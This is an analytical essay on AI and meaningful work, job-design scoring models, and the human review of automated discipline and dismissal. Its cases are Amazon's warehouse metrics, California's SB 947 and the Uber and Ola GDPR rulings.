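In *Meaningful Work and Workplace Democracy* (2014), Ruth Yeoman builds on the philosopher Susan Wolf, for whom meaning arises when a person is attached to something worth the attachment. On Yeoman's account, work is meaningful only if it matters to the person doing it and deserves to matter. The fraud team may love their work, but it isn't meaningful because fraud doesn't deserve to matter.

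The usual example of meaningless work is Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to push a rock up a mountain forever. Bankins and Formosa point out that his job is boring, repetitive and simple, that it helps nobody, and that he did not choose it. They also mention Albert Camus, who imagined Sisyphus finding a scornful happiness in it. If meaning were only a feeling, that happiness would make his work meaningful.

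AI can strengthen one half of meaningful work while weakening the other. Suppose the new system gets money to families with flooded kitchens in two days instead of three weeks. The claims department's work has become more valuable, but Jonas may feel that he no longer contributes much to it. An employer who measures only staff satisfaction or only results for customers will miss one of these changes.

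The difficulty is who decides which work is valuable. An insurer's managers, for example, tend to consider the company's work valuable. Yeoman regards meaningful work as a fundamental human need and wants workers to have equal authority in interpreting what their work is worth, so her book argues for democracy at work. Such democracy goes well beyond the consultation in the assessment list.

### Scoring a job

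Psychologists have mostly taken a more practical route and looked for the features of a job that make people experience it as meaningful. J. Richard Hackman and Greg Oldham published the best-known version, the job characteristics model, in 1976. It has five features:

- *Skill variety* is the range of different skills the job calls for.
- *Task identity* is the degree to which a person completes a whole piece of work and sees the result.
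- *Task significance* is the effect of the work on other people.
- *Autonomy* is the freedom to schedule the work and decide how to do it.
- *Feedback* is how clearly the work itself shows whether one is doing it well.

The model is still in use. *Job characteristics that enrich clinician-educators' career*, a survey of American paediatricians who also teach, describes how the features are supposed to affect people. Skill variety, task identity and task significance make a job feel meaningful. Autonomy makes people feel responsible for the outcome, and feedback lets them know the results. According to the model, a job satisfies and motivates people only if they experience all three psychological states.

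Hackman and Oldham combined the features, each scored from 1 to 7, into a single "motivating potential score":

(skill variety + task identity + task significance) / 3 × autonomy × feedback

The result ranges from 1 to 343. Because the first three scores are averaged, a high one can make up for a low one. Autonomy and feedback are multipliers, so a low score on either pulls down the whole result.

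With invented scores, Jonas's job comes out like this in three versions:

| | Before AI | Approving AI drafts | Deciding when to use AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill variety | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Task identity | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Task significance | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Autonomy | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Feedback | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Motivating potential score | 100 | 45 | 150 |
| Simple sum of the five scores | 24 | 17 | 26 |

Before AI, the total is (6 + 5 + 4) / 3 × 5 × 4 = 100. When Jonas only approves drafts, he no longer follows a claim from the first phone call to the payment, and he uses fewer of his skills. His feedback improves, because the system shows him every evening which decisions customers have appealed, but the total falls to (3 + 2 + 4) / 3 × 3 × 5 = 45. In the last version, Jonas keeps his own claims and decides which parts to give to the AI. He lets it summarise a 60-page builder's report, for example,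 but still phones the customer himself. The total is then (5 + 5 + 5) / 3 × 6 × 5 = 150.

The score rises from 100 to 150 entirely because Jonas has more autonomy and feedback, which give him more responsibility and better information about his results. The three features that make work feel meaningful average 5 in both versions, so by the model's logic his work is no more meaningful than before. The score measures how motivating a job is, which is broader than how meaningful it is.

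The evidence also goes against multiplying. Hackman and Oldham tested the model on 658 employees in 62 jobs, and the formula did not clearly outperform simpler ways of combining the scores. In 1987, Yitzhak Fried and Gerald Ferris pooled the results of nearly 200 studies and found that adding up the features predicted people's responses to their jobs better than the formula did. One likely reason is that multiplication magnifies measurement errors. If Jonas hesitates between rating his autonomy before AI as 5 or 6, the formula gives 100 or 120, while the sum gives 24 or 25.

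Adding keeps the three versions in the same order but shrinks the differences between them. Approving drafts lowers Jonas's score by 29 per cent instead of 55, and deciding when to use AI raises it by 8 per cent instead of 50. A consultant who wanted to sell the insurer a job redesign would have good reason to prefer the formula, because it shows larger effects.

The choice of features is also open to question. *The Priest, the Sex Worker, and the CEO*, which compares motivation across types of job, adds several that the original model lacked, including prestige, power, safety and relationships with other people. Predicting the effect of AI by scoring tasks one at a time is risky too. *Creating a model of cross-task motivation* describes a 1991 study of 67 jobs by Wong and Campion, in which the motivational value of the tasks correlated only moderately with that of the job as a whole. This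 result fits Willems and colleagues' point about interdependent tasks, although the study did not test the formula.

### Accounts written for robots and AI

Recent writers on robots and AI have mostly extended this list of features. In 2020, Jilles Smids, Sven Nyholm and Hannah Berkers proposed five aspects of meaningful work: pursuing a purpose, social relationships, exercising skills and developing oneself, self-esteem and recognition, and autonomy. Their list includes purpose and recognition, which are missing from ALTAI's work questions. A robot can improve or worsen most of the five aspects. As Ghosh and colleagues summarise the argument, a robot that takes over repetitive tasks may leave people the more stimulating ones, but may also leave them fewer colleagues to talk to.

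Bankins and Formosa start from Hackman and Oldham and add elements from a more humanistic model, which is about becoming oneself and serving others. Their list includes task integrity (doing a whole piece of work instead of fragments), the cultivation and use of skills, task significance, autonomy, and belonging to a group. Their idea of autonomy is wider than Hackman and Oldham's because it includes freedom from intrusive monitoring. If Jonas may arrange his day as he likes while software records every click, he scores high on autonomy under the older definition but lower under theirs.

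They then distinguish three ways an employer can use AI: to take over some of a person's tasks, to create new work "tending the machine", or to amplify what the person can do. At the insurer, the AI might settle claims for broken windows without Jonas, give him the job of correcting addresses it has misread, or find him similar past cases for a difficult fire. One product could do all three. Its effect on his work depends largely on how the insurer sets it up. Interesting work may also shift from one employee to another, such as the colleague who writes the rules for the AI.

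John Danaher and Sven Nyholm focus on one good, achievement. They argued in 2021 that automation can create "achievement gaps", in which the work still produces something valuable but no worker can take much credit for it. In their view, the size of an achievement depends on the value of the result, how much the person contributed to it, how much effort or sacrifice it took, and whether the person acted voluntarily. When Jonas approves a good draft, the family still gets its money, but the payment is less of an achievement for him because he contributed less and put in less effort.

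Some experimental evidence supports this. In a study by Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026), in *The New Social Image*, 50 participants judged videos of a team meeting in which an AI took part. They generally reported more ownership of the work and more meaning when the AI was less competent or took less initiative. Employers are unlikely to buy less competent AI for this reason, but they could let staff decide when it contributes.

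Critics have questioned the idea of an achievement gap more than the worry behind it. *Workplace automation without achievement gaps* accepts that automation may threaten achievement at work but argues that talk of "gaps" rests on ambiguous concepts. Scripter, in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, separates a weak version of the thesis, that some gaps may appear, from a strong one, that automation may reduce the possibilities for achievement on balance. The weak version is hard to deny, and Jonas is an example of it. Assessing the strong version requires counting the new achievements that AI makes possible, such as a two-person firm designing and selling a product it could not have built before, and nobody has a good way to count them.

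AI's effects on the different goods of work can also offset or worsen each other. According to *The impacts of generative AI on the meaningfulness of creative work* (2026), AI opens creative work to more people and lets one person do more of a project. The article also describes the risks of deskilling, isolation, and a shift from creating things to choosing among things the AI has made. A designer may find that shift liberating or dispiriting, depending on which part of the job she cared about.

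### Whether policy should promote meaningful work

The main objection to the aim of meaningful work is based on the fact that people care about different things. In *Meaningful Work and Market Socialism* (1987), the philosopher Richard Arneson defines meaningful work as interesting work that calls for intelligence and initiative, leaves people largely free to decide how to do it, and gives them a democratic say in the enterprise. He accepts that many people want this, but others would rather have higher pay, shorter hours or a job they can forget after work. If the state guarantees meaningful work, it favours one group's idea of a good life and makes the other group help to pay for it. Arneson thinks the state should instead give people a fair share of resources and let them choose their own mix of work, pay and leisure.

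If approving drafts were quick enough for the insurer to offer its handlers a four-day week at full pay, Jonas would hate the bargain, but his colleague Petra, who is writing a novel, would gladly take it. It is hard to see why public policy should favour his preference over hers. Bankins and Formosa concede much of this. They hold that employers have a real moral reason to offer meaningful work, but that other considerations, such as efficiency, can outweigh it, and they accept that some workers will trade meaning for income or leisure.

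Schwartz and Roessler offer a reply that a defender of free choice has to take seriously. If dull work gradually makes people less able or less willing to direct their own lives, a state committed to free choice cannot ignore it, just as it cannot ignore a contract in which somebody sells their future freedom. The argument depends on the evidence about how work shapes people. Kohn and Schooler's results give it some support, but they would hardly justify stopping Petra from taking her four-day week.

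A more practical reply is that few people are offered Arneson's choice. An employer designs the job and then advertises it as a package. Jonas cannot get back his phone calls with customers by accepting five per cent less pay, and he may be no more able than Ana to escape the software by changing employers. Market outcomes are therefore weak evidence of what he and his colleagues would have preferred. Arneson could answer that the remedy is to give workers more bargaining power, without an official view of which jobs are meaningful. That is a fair answer, and it makes prior consultation more important than any list of features.

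The objection also has less force against the guidelines than against a law, because the guidelines are voluntary and an employer need not be neutral about the good life in the way a liberal state may have to be. *Employers have a duty of beneficence to design for meaningful work* argues that employers who introduce AI owe their staff *opportunities* for meaningful work, and that Kantian ethics, consequentialism and virtue ethics all support this duty. Petra can decline an opportunity. The insurer could let each handler choose between approving drafts and handling whole claims, as long as it needs people for both.

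### Where autonomy and meaning come apart

The High-Level Expert Group on AI did not explain why it put meaningful work under respect for human autonomy, but the drafting history suggests one reason. The group's *Draft Ethics Guidelines* had a principle of beneficence, "Do Good", under which AI should improve individual and collective well-being. Meaningful work would have fitted there, but the group had dropped this principle by the time it added the aim of meaningful work, and autonomy was probably the closest remaining principle. In the assessment list, the questions about work come under societal and environmental well-being instead.

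A better reason is that, on Schwartz's argument, self-determination at work is a large part of self-determination in life, and autonomy appears in some form in all the accounts above. But in most of them it is one element among several, so a job can give a worker autonomy without being meaningful, or the reverse.

Petra, for example, finds approving drafts dull, but she knows what the work is like, has an alternative and still chooses it. Moving her back to whole claims for the sake of her fulfilment would override a decision about her own life, so an employer who respects her autonomy would leave her with the drafts.

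A paramedic may be in the opposite position. Dispatch software sends her from one emergency to the next, and strict protocols determine most of what she does there. Yet the work takes skill and saves lives. Suppose she scores 6 for skill variety, 5 for task identity, 7 for significance, 2 for autonomy and 5 for feedback. Her total is 60 under Hackman and Oldham's formula, well below the 100 that Jonas had before AI. If the scores are simply added, her total is 25, just above his 24. Under the formula, tight control ruins a good job, but the evidence favours adding the scores, which means that tight control only makes the job somewhat worse.

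Oversight can also increase autonomy without making the work more meaningful. Suppose the insurer keeps Jonas working on AI drafts but gives him full power to change or reject any of them, which raises his autonomy from 3 to 6. His motivating potential score doubles from 45 to 90, but skill variety, task identity and task significance still average 3 because he sees only the last step of each claim.

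## Amazon's warehouse software and California's law on automated dismissal

Jonas could at least reject what his software proposed, but a warehouse worker whose scanner data show a slow morning cannot. Amazon's warehouses are unusually well documented because disputes in the United States and an investigation in France have made many of the company's internal rules public.

### From a scan to a dismissal

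Stowers, who put incoming goods on shelves, scan each item with a handheld device, as pickers do. The software calculates their hourly item rate and their "time off task", the minutes that pass without a scan. A Canadian worker told PressProgress that Amazon follows both figures closely from the first scan of the day (*Leaked Documents Show How Amazon's Automated Systems Force Canadian Workers to Scan*).

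Amazon's *Accumulated TOT Guidelines* (2023), internal rules for the JFK8 warehouse on Staten Island in New York, show how these minutes can cost someone the job. (The year is that of a published copy. The rules are older, since Vice's *Internal Documents Show Amazon's Dystopian System for Tracking Workers Every Minute* (2022) had already described them.) A tool adds up every gap of at least five minutes. The manager then subtracts 12 minutes for team meetings and 17 for each of the two paid breaks, which last 15 minutes. A worker with 81 minutes of gaps therefore has 81 − 12 − 2 × 17 = 35 minutes of time off task. The consequence depends on that total and on the worker's warnings for time off task over the past 12 months:

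| Time off task in one day | No earlier warning | On a first written warning | On a final written warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–59 minutes | First written warning | Final written warning | Dismissal |
| 60–119 minutes | Final written warning | Final written warning | Dismissal |
| 120 minutes or more | Dismissal | Dismissal | Dismissal |

Late in each shift, managers look up the "top offender" on their team and hold a "seek to understand" conversation with that worker. If the worker names a real barrier, such as a fault in the tracking system, the manager deducts that time. Human resources (HR) must approve any warning, and the manager must deliver it by the end of the worker's next shift. Directly employed staff with 90 days' service, but not agency workers, can appeal certain disciplinary actions to the site leader or to a panel made up mostly of fellow workers.

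The formal process includes a good deal of human oversight, and HR has some discretion over whether the minutes warrant a warning. But the manager's conversation is mostly about which minutes to subtract, and the template for the warning letter uses the phrase "were observed to be off-task", which wrongly implies that a person was watching.

Reuters' *Behind Amazon's 13,000 Disciplinary Notices at New York Warehouse* (2022) reports that Amazon's Staten Island site issued more than 13,000 disciplinary notices in the year to April 2020, when about 5,300 people worked there, or roughly two and a half per worker. The notices also covered mistakes. One worker's write-up listed 22 errors, including counting 19 products in a bin that held 20.

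### The Baltimore letter

The best-known evidence on dismissals is a letter that Amazon's lawyer sent on 4 September 2018 to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that handles complaints of unfair labour practices. The letter concerned a worker dismissed from Amazon's Baltimore warehouse, and the news site The Verge published it in April 2019. It described a system that generates warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors", according to CBS News' *Amazon under fire for software that recommends firing workers*. Between August 2017 and September 2018, Amazon dismissed about 300 full-time workers at the site for inefficiency. CBS puts this at roughly 10 per cent of the workforce, but it would be 12 per cent if the site had about 2,500 full-time staff, the figure given in SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026).

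Amazon replied that it was "absolutely not true" that an automatic system dismissed anyone. The company said the outside lawyer had made a mistake and that it was correcting the record with the board, according to KUOW's *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot*. Amazon also said supervisors could override the process, according to Technical.ly's *Amazon fired 300 Baltimore fulfillment center employees in a year over productivity*.

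The lawyer's and the company's accounts are easier to reconcile than the denial suggests. Even in the letter, as KUOW describes it, managers could stop a warning if the worker's explanation satisfied them. If the process continued to dismissal unless someone intervened, both accounts are partly right. It matters how often supervisors intervened, but the number of dismissals doesn't show this.

An override also does not change the target. According to Human Resources Online, Amazon changed a site's rates only when more than 75 per cent of its workers were meeting them. If those changes were mostly increases, as seems likely, a workforce that sped up to avoid dismissal would eventually have had to speed up again.

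Amazon revised its time off task metric in June 2021. In *Update on our vision to be Earth's Best Employer*, a message to US operations staff, Clark, the head of its consumer business, wrote that the company would now average the metric over a longer period. Averaging helps a worker who has one bad day, but not one who loses 35 minutes every day. Under the Staten Island table, a worker with 65 minutes on Monday and 5 on each of the next four days would have received a final written warning, but the five-day average is only 17 minutes. Clark gave neither the length of the new period nor new thresholds. He also wrote that the metric is mainly for finding faults in tools and processes and only secondarily for identifying underperformers, which fits poorly with instructions to look for the "top offender".

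### The French regulator and the appeal

In France, the dispute was about whether Amazon may collect such figures in the first place. In December 2023 the data protection authority, the CNIL, fined Amazon France Logistique €32 million under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) objects to three indicators:

- "Stow Machine Gun" signals an error when someone scans an item less than 1.25 seconds after the one before.
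- "Idle time" signals that a scanner has been inactive for ten minutes or more.
- "Latency under ten minutes" signals interruptions of between one and ten minutes.

The CNIL accepted that Amazon needs precise data to run a warehouse. It objected that workers might have to justify even a very short pause, and that Amazon kept every indicator on every worker for 31 days. It considered real-time data and weekly totals enough for supervisors who want to help or reassign someone. The monitoring put several thousand people under "continuous pressure".

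Amazon appealed and won most of the case. On 23 December 2025 the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, held all three indicators lawful and cut the fine to €15 million, as PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring* reports. The court reasoned that the stowing indicator detects handling errors and does not set a speed, and that the idle time indicator ignores pauses shorter than ten minutes. It also described the latency indicator more narrowly than the CNIL had, saying it covered only the time just before and after scheduled breaks. The court still found the 31-day storage to be a breach.

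The court's reasoning would be harder to apply to Staten Island, where the tool counted gaps of five minutes or more and managers used the total to discipline people. Still, the ruling lets French warehouses collect the same measurements, though they must keep them for less time.

### Who signs, and who takes the blame

Amazon's defence in Baltimore was that a human could step in, but a supervisor with that power may still rubber-stamp the system's output unread. The researcher Ben Wagner gave this arrangement a name in 2019. In a passage that SmarterArticles quotes, he defines "quasi-automation" as using humans as a "basic rubber-stamping mechanism" in a process that is otherwise completely automated. His worry was legal as well as practical, because rules that apply only to fully automated decisions stop applying once someone signs. (In a case about Uber drivers, a Dutch court refused to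 let a merely symbolic human act count.)

The signature also affects who answers for a mistake. In 2019 the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish described a "moral crumple zone", named after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the passengers. When a highly automated system fails, the nearest human may take the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology and the people who chose it. On Staten Island, the obvious candidate is the area manager, whose name goes on the warning even though someone else chose the five-minute setting. The concept fits Baltimore less well, because the public blame there went to Amazon itself, which passed it on to the lawyer who had described the system.

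### What California's law requires

Governor Gavin Newsom approved California's SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. State senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, argued that AI systems can raise productivity but are prone to "errors, bias, and misjudgments" (Kobie, 2026, *California bans firing by 'robo boss'*).

The act defines an automated decision system broadly, as any computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that issues a simplified output, such as a score or a recommendation, according to the full text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026). The output must assist or replace a person's discretionary decision and materially affect people. A ranking of workers by time off task seems to fit, but an employer might argue that the software only adds up minutes, as a calculator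 does, and the act exempts calculators and databases. The act applies to public and private employers of any size, according to *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) by CDF Labor Law, a firm that represents employers.

The duties depend on how far the employer relies on the system:

| Reliance on the system | What the act requires for discipline or dismissal |
|---|---|
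| Sole | The employer may not do this |
| Primary | A human must corroborate the decision; the employee gets a written notice and, on request, a description of their own data |
| Less than primary | No review, notice or data description |

The act does not define "primarily". SB 7, an earlier bill, used the same pair of words, and Fisher Phillips' *California Set to Restrict AI Use in the Workplace* (2026) criticizes the lack of clear guidance on where one ends and the other begins. An employer therefore has a reason to record a second factor, however minor, and call the software one input among several. The act limits this tactic by placing the burden of proof on the employer once someone has shown that a system was used to make the decision. The employer must then prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules.

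The act lets the reviewer corroborate an output without a second source, by using the same data that produced it. The reviewer may also use other relevant information, such as managers' evaluations, personnel files, work products, peer reviews or witness interviews. CDF Labor Law tells employers that a reviewer will need to go through these other materials, which is cautious advice because the act makes them optional. A June 2026 version was stricter and required an independent investigation, according to the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026), but the legislature dropped this requirement. The employer may not use the output if the reviewer cannot corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

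The notice comes with the decision and must state that the employer relied primarily on a system and that a human corroborated the output. It must also name someone to contact and mention the ban on retaliation. It need not give the threshold or the reason for the dismissal, and the act creates no right of appeal.

Only the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the act, so a dismissed worker cannot sue under it. The civil penalty is $500 per violation. An employer that unlawfully dismissed 300 workers, the number dismissed at the Baltimore site in about a year, would owe $150,000 if each dismissal counted as one violation. The other remedies pose a greater risk to a large employer. They include punitive damages, legal fees and, in CDF Labor Law's interpretation, reinstatement.

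### SB 7, the unions and the employers

SB 947 is the second attempt, after Newsom vetoed SB 7 in October 2025, objecting to its "unfocused notification requirements". Crowell's *California SB 947 No Robo Bosses Act* describes the new bill as a response to his concerns. SB 7 would have required employers to tell workers about such systems before using them, while SB 947 requires notice only to people whom the employer has already disciplined or dismissed. The earlier bill also restricted the collection of data on workers and barred employers from relying mainly on customer ratings. SB 947 allows a reviewer to use online customer reviews to corroborate a dismissal. The version McNerney introduced let workers sue, but that provision was also removed before the final vote.

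The loss of advance notice matters most for oversight. Workers who know beforehand that a five-minute gap counts against them can object to the rule, or at least plan around it. If they first learn of the rule when they are dismissed, they can only dispute how the employer applied it.

The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored the bill. Its president, Lorena Gonzalez, welcomed the bill and three related laws as a way "to ensure human oversight over this technology" (California Governor's Office, *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections*, 2026). One of the related laws bans AI surveillance that infers workers' emotions. The headline of CalMatters' *On AI, Newsom gives labor only some of what it demanded* (2026) indicates that the unions had wanted more. Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center told Merchant that the package was a breakthrough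 but that much remained to be done (*California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, 2026).

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because of compliance costs and potential penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The cost argument was stronger against SB 7, which would have required notices for much more than dismissals. SB 947 requires work only when an employer relies primarily on a system to punish a worker, and a review that just repeats the software's calculations costs very little. A thorough review costs more, but it is the only kind likely to help the worker. Employers have a better complaint about the word "primarily", since they cannot tell in advance which decisions the act covers.

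### One dismissal under the new law

Denise is a hypothetical stower in Fresno, California, whose employer uses the Staten Island thresholds. She has been on a final written warning since March 2027, after a day with 62 minutes off task. On 14 September her scanner records four gaps outside meetings and breaks, of 14, 12, 9 and 6 minutes. The gaps total 41 minutes, and the software flags her for dismissal. Her employer accepts that it relies primarily on the software, so Marcus from HR has to review the case.

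Marcus could add up the gaps in the scanner log, get 41, and then find the final warning in Denise's personnel file. He would have used both the original data and one of the act's own examples of supporting evidence without learning why she stopped scanning. The warning came from the same software, so he would be using an earlier output to help confirm a later one.

Or he could call the maintenance team and learn that the conveyor jammed for 14 minutes. Without those minutes, Denise has 27, below the threshold of 30. A colleague might add that she sat with him for 9 minutes when he felt faint, which would leave 18. Marcus would have to conclude that the flag was misleading, and the employer could not use it to dismiss her.

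Her job depends on which of these reviews he does, and the act does not clearly require the better one. The Labor Commissioner or a court could decide that repeating a sum corroborates nothing. Until then, an employer can argue that the text allows it. (Experiments with hiring software have tested how often reviewers catch such errors when they do look.)

If Marcus only repeats the sum, Denise gets a notice that a human corroborated the output. She can ask for a description of her own data and will probably learn about the four gaps. The maintenance record isn't data about her, so she may never see the one document that could save her job. She can tell Marcus about the jam, but he doesn't have to reopen the case. Her remaining option under the act is to complain to the Labor Commissioner, where the burden of proof would help her.

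### What the reviewer cannot change

Even if Marcus is conscientious, he can correct only the 41 minutes. He cannot change the five-minute gap, the 30-minute threshold, the 12-month record, the item rate or the number of people on the shift. In the EU guidelines' terms, he is a human in the loop. SB 947 does not require a human on the loop, who would monitor whether the thresholds keep flagging people with bad backs, or a human in command, who would decide whether the warehouse should count gaps at all.

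The act limits the system's design in one respect, by barring employers from using a system to break labour, safety or civil rights law. A separate California law from 2021 requires large warehouse employers to disclose quotas in writing and bans quotas that leave no time for meal, rest or toilet breaks, but employers still set the pace of work within the limits of both laws.

The metric affects workers' autonomy long before anyone is dismissed. In the Staten Island guidelines, Amazon openly said it wanted workers to know about the auditing and "own their own time", not to write everyone up. Even if the thorough review saves Denise's job, the next morning she will still try to get to the toilet and back in under five minutes, and she may think twice before sitting down with a colleague who feels faint. The same goes for the many people on her shift whom the software never flags and whose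 cases no reviewer will ever open.

SB 947 does better at protecting workers from arbitrary power, which is the kind of freedom that concerns Pettit. An employer that relies primarily on a score can no longer dismiss Denise without giving her a named contact and some account of the data. But the employer chooses, instructs and pays the reviewer. Amazon's appeal panel is a stronger check in this respect than anything the act requires, because most of its members are fellow workers.

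The act does not apply where a union contract explicitly waives it, sets pay and working conditions, and protects workers from algorithmic management. Such a contract could protect workers more than the act does by lowering the item rate or making the software ignore gaps under fifteen minutes, changes that no reviewer can make. Denise, like most private-sector workers in the United States, has no union to negotiate one.

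## Uber and Ola drivers: when human review is only symbolic

Ride-hailing drivers usually have even less job security than Denise, because the platforms tend to treat them as self-employed and can end their income by blocking an account. But in Europe they can use the GDPR, which protects anyone whose personal data a company processes, employee or not. Drivers for Uber and for Ola Cabs, an Indian ride-hailing company, used it in Amsterdam, where they persuaded an appeal court to look at what Uber's human reviewers had actually done.

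### How the app manages drivers

According to ComplyCloud, Uber's software groups nearby drivers and passengers and looks for the best combination of matches, rather than simply sending each passenger the nearest driver. This method is called batched matching. Suppose Driver A is two minutes from the first passenger and three from the second, while Driver B is four minutes from the first and nine from the second. If the first passenger gets the nearest driver, Driver A, the two passengers wait a total of 2 + 9 = 11 minutes. Swapping the drivers reduces the total to 4 + 3 = 7 minutes.

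Other software sets the price of each trip in advance and keeps a running average of passengers' ratings. Ola also calculated an earnings profile and a "fraud probability score" for its drivers, and used both when allocating work, according to Worker Info Exchange's *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU over Uber* (2023).

Uber's fraud software checks drivers' behaviour against dozens of rules. It typically flags drivers suspected of taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare or accepting trips they don't mean to complete, according to Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. A flag can lead to a temporary block or to permanent deactivation, which ends the driver's contract. Deactivations are much rarer than matches and do far more damage, so human review of them is both more feasible and more important.

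### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still automate such a decision if that is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

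Article 22 does not apply to a decision in which a human really takes part, so Wagner's worry about rubber-stamping arises here too. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities are meant to prevent rubber-stamping. Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that they require more than a symbolic gesture, and that the person intervening must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

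In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of its package to simplify the EU's digital laws. Under the proposal, a company could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. People would keep the right to ask for human intervention afterwards. This would move human review from before a driver is blocked to afterwards, when their income has already stopped.

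### Four deactivated drivers

Worker Info Exchange, a group that helps gig workers obtain their data, supported three linked cases. The claimants were members of Britain's App Drivers & Couriers Union and a driver based in Portugal. Four drivers challenged Uber for deactivating their accounts over alleged fraud, six wanted data from Uber, and three wanted data from Ola.

Uber won the deactivation case at first. It told the Amsterdam District Court that a specialised team investigated every fraud signal and that two team members had to agree before Uber closed an account. In March 2021 the court accepted this as meaningful human involvement, according to De Clercq. In the Ola case, though, the court ordered the company to explain the logic of a fully automated decision. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) describe this as the first time a Dutch court had recognised a right to such an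 explanation.

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed the deactivation ruling for three of the four drivers. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that Uber's internal rules required the team to examine facts beyond the software's information before confirming fraud. But the court found that Uber had not shown the review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act".

Uber had not explained how its staff in Krakow had influenced the outcome, or what qualifications and knowledge they had. The court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these three drivers or let them give their side. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the case, there were also no examples or figures for drivers the team had spoken to after a temporary block, before deciding whether to make it permanent.

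The fourth driver lost his case. Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, which the drivers' side did not dispute, and the court found that the interview made real human intervention sufficiently plausible.

The court found that Uber had failed to show what the reviewers in Krakow did. Two careful people may still have studied each file, but only Uber could show that, so it is reasonable that Uber lost. The interview is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a reviewer can listen to a driver after already making the decision.

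### What the companies had to explain

The GDPR also gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. The appeal court required the companies to disclose the factors in a decision and their relative weights at an aggregate level, in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons. Uber had to explain how it used drivers' data to set pay and allocate trips, and Ola had to explain its earnings profiles and fraud scores.

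Matching one driver with one passenger rarely matters much to anyone, so it was not obvious that decisions about pay and trip allocation counted as significant. The court looked at Uber's pricing as a whole. The pricing applied to every passenger, so a series of small decisions together determined what a driver could earn.

Uber and Ola objected that disclosure would reveal trade secrets, and Uber added that it would help fraudsters avoid detection. That is a real risk, since a driver who knew the software flagged detours of more than three kilometres could keep them just under that limit. But the court held that it did not justify withholding everything. The companies could reveal part of the logic and still protect their business.

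Metikoš welcomes this but objects that the court limited the right to an explanation to fully automated decisions. If a person takes the final decision, the driver has no claim to an explanation of the algorithm, even if it played a crucial part. For this reason, the court did not find that Uber had wrongly refused the request for information from the driver it had interviewed. Metikoš prefers the broader reading that Austria's data protection authority gave the same provision in 2020.

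The other drivers won their case but did not get their explanation quickly. In October 2023 the District Court found that Uber had still not complied for two of them, one from Britain and one from Portugal. By then Uber owed €584,000 in penalties, or 146 days at €4,000 a day, and Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) notes that the daily penalty was still running. According to the drivers' union, ADCU, Uber had only supplied more information about the human review that the appeal court had already dismissed as symbolic.

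In a separate class action over pay and trip allocation, WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, a summary of the claim, argues that Uber breaks Article 22 by automating both. According to a preliminary estimate made for the claimants, 48 per cent of the drivers in a Dutch dataset earned less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. No court has tested this estimate, which also implies that about half the drivers had no such loss.

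### The fine of 2026

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million. The investigation covered 2018 to 2022 and began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. In the court case, Uber could not show that its staff had been sufficiently involved. In the decisions behind the fine, the authority found no human involvement at all, as CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) explains. The software had blocked some drivers temporarily over suspected fraud and others, sometimes permanently, over low ratings.

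Uber has appealed. It denies ever automating a permanent deactivation and, Sterling reports, argues that the fraud suspensions were usually brief. ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the authority examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago".

Uber also called the fine disproportionate because so few drivers were affected. It said it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. The small number may be a fair argument against the size of the fine, but it weakens any claim that human review was impractical, because one employee spending an hour on each case could have reviewed all 126 in a little over three weeks.

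### When the score is already the decision

The Amsterdam court examined what Uber's reviewers had done. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered the automated score behind a decision, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it replied that it only supplied scores and that the bank made the decisions.

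The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost every case. If the court had ruled otherwise, SCHUFA could have said it made no decision, and the bank could not have explained a score it had not calculated.

OnLabor's *Regulating AI in the Employment Relationship in the European Union* (2026) applies this to work. If an employer uses software to rank staff for promotion and a manager merely approves the ranking, the promotion decision may count as fully automated. The same reasoning should apply when a platform closes accounts based on a fraud score, though in the SCHUFA case one company made the score and another used it.

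The ruling makes it important to know how often people depart from the score. If a platform's reviewers confirm 99 of every 100 fraud flags, they may be rubber-stamping them, or the flags may be very accurate. The rate alone doesn't show which, but it gives a driver's lawyer good reason to ask.

### What the Platform Work Directive adds

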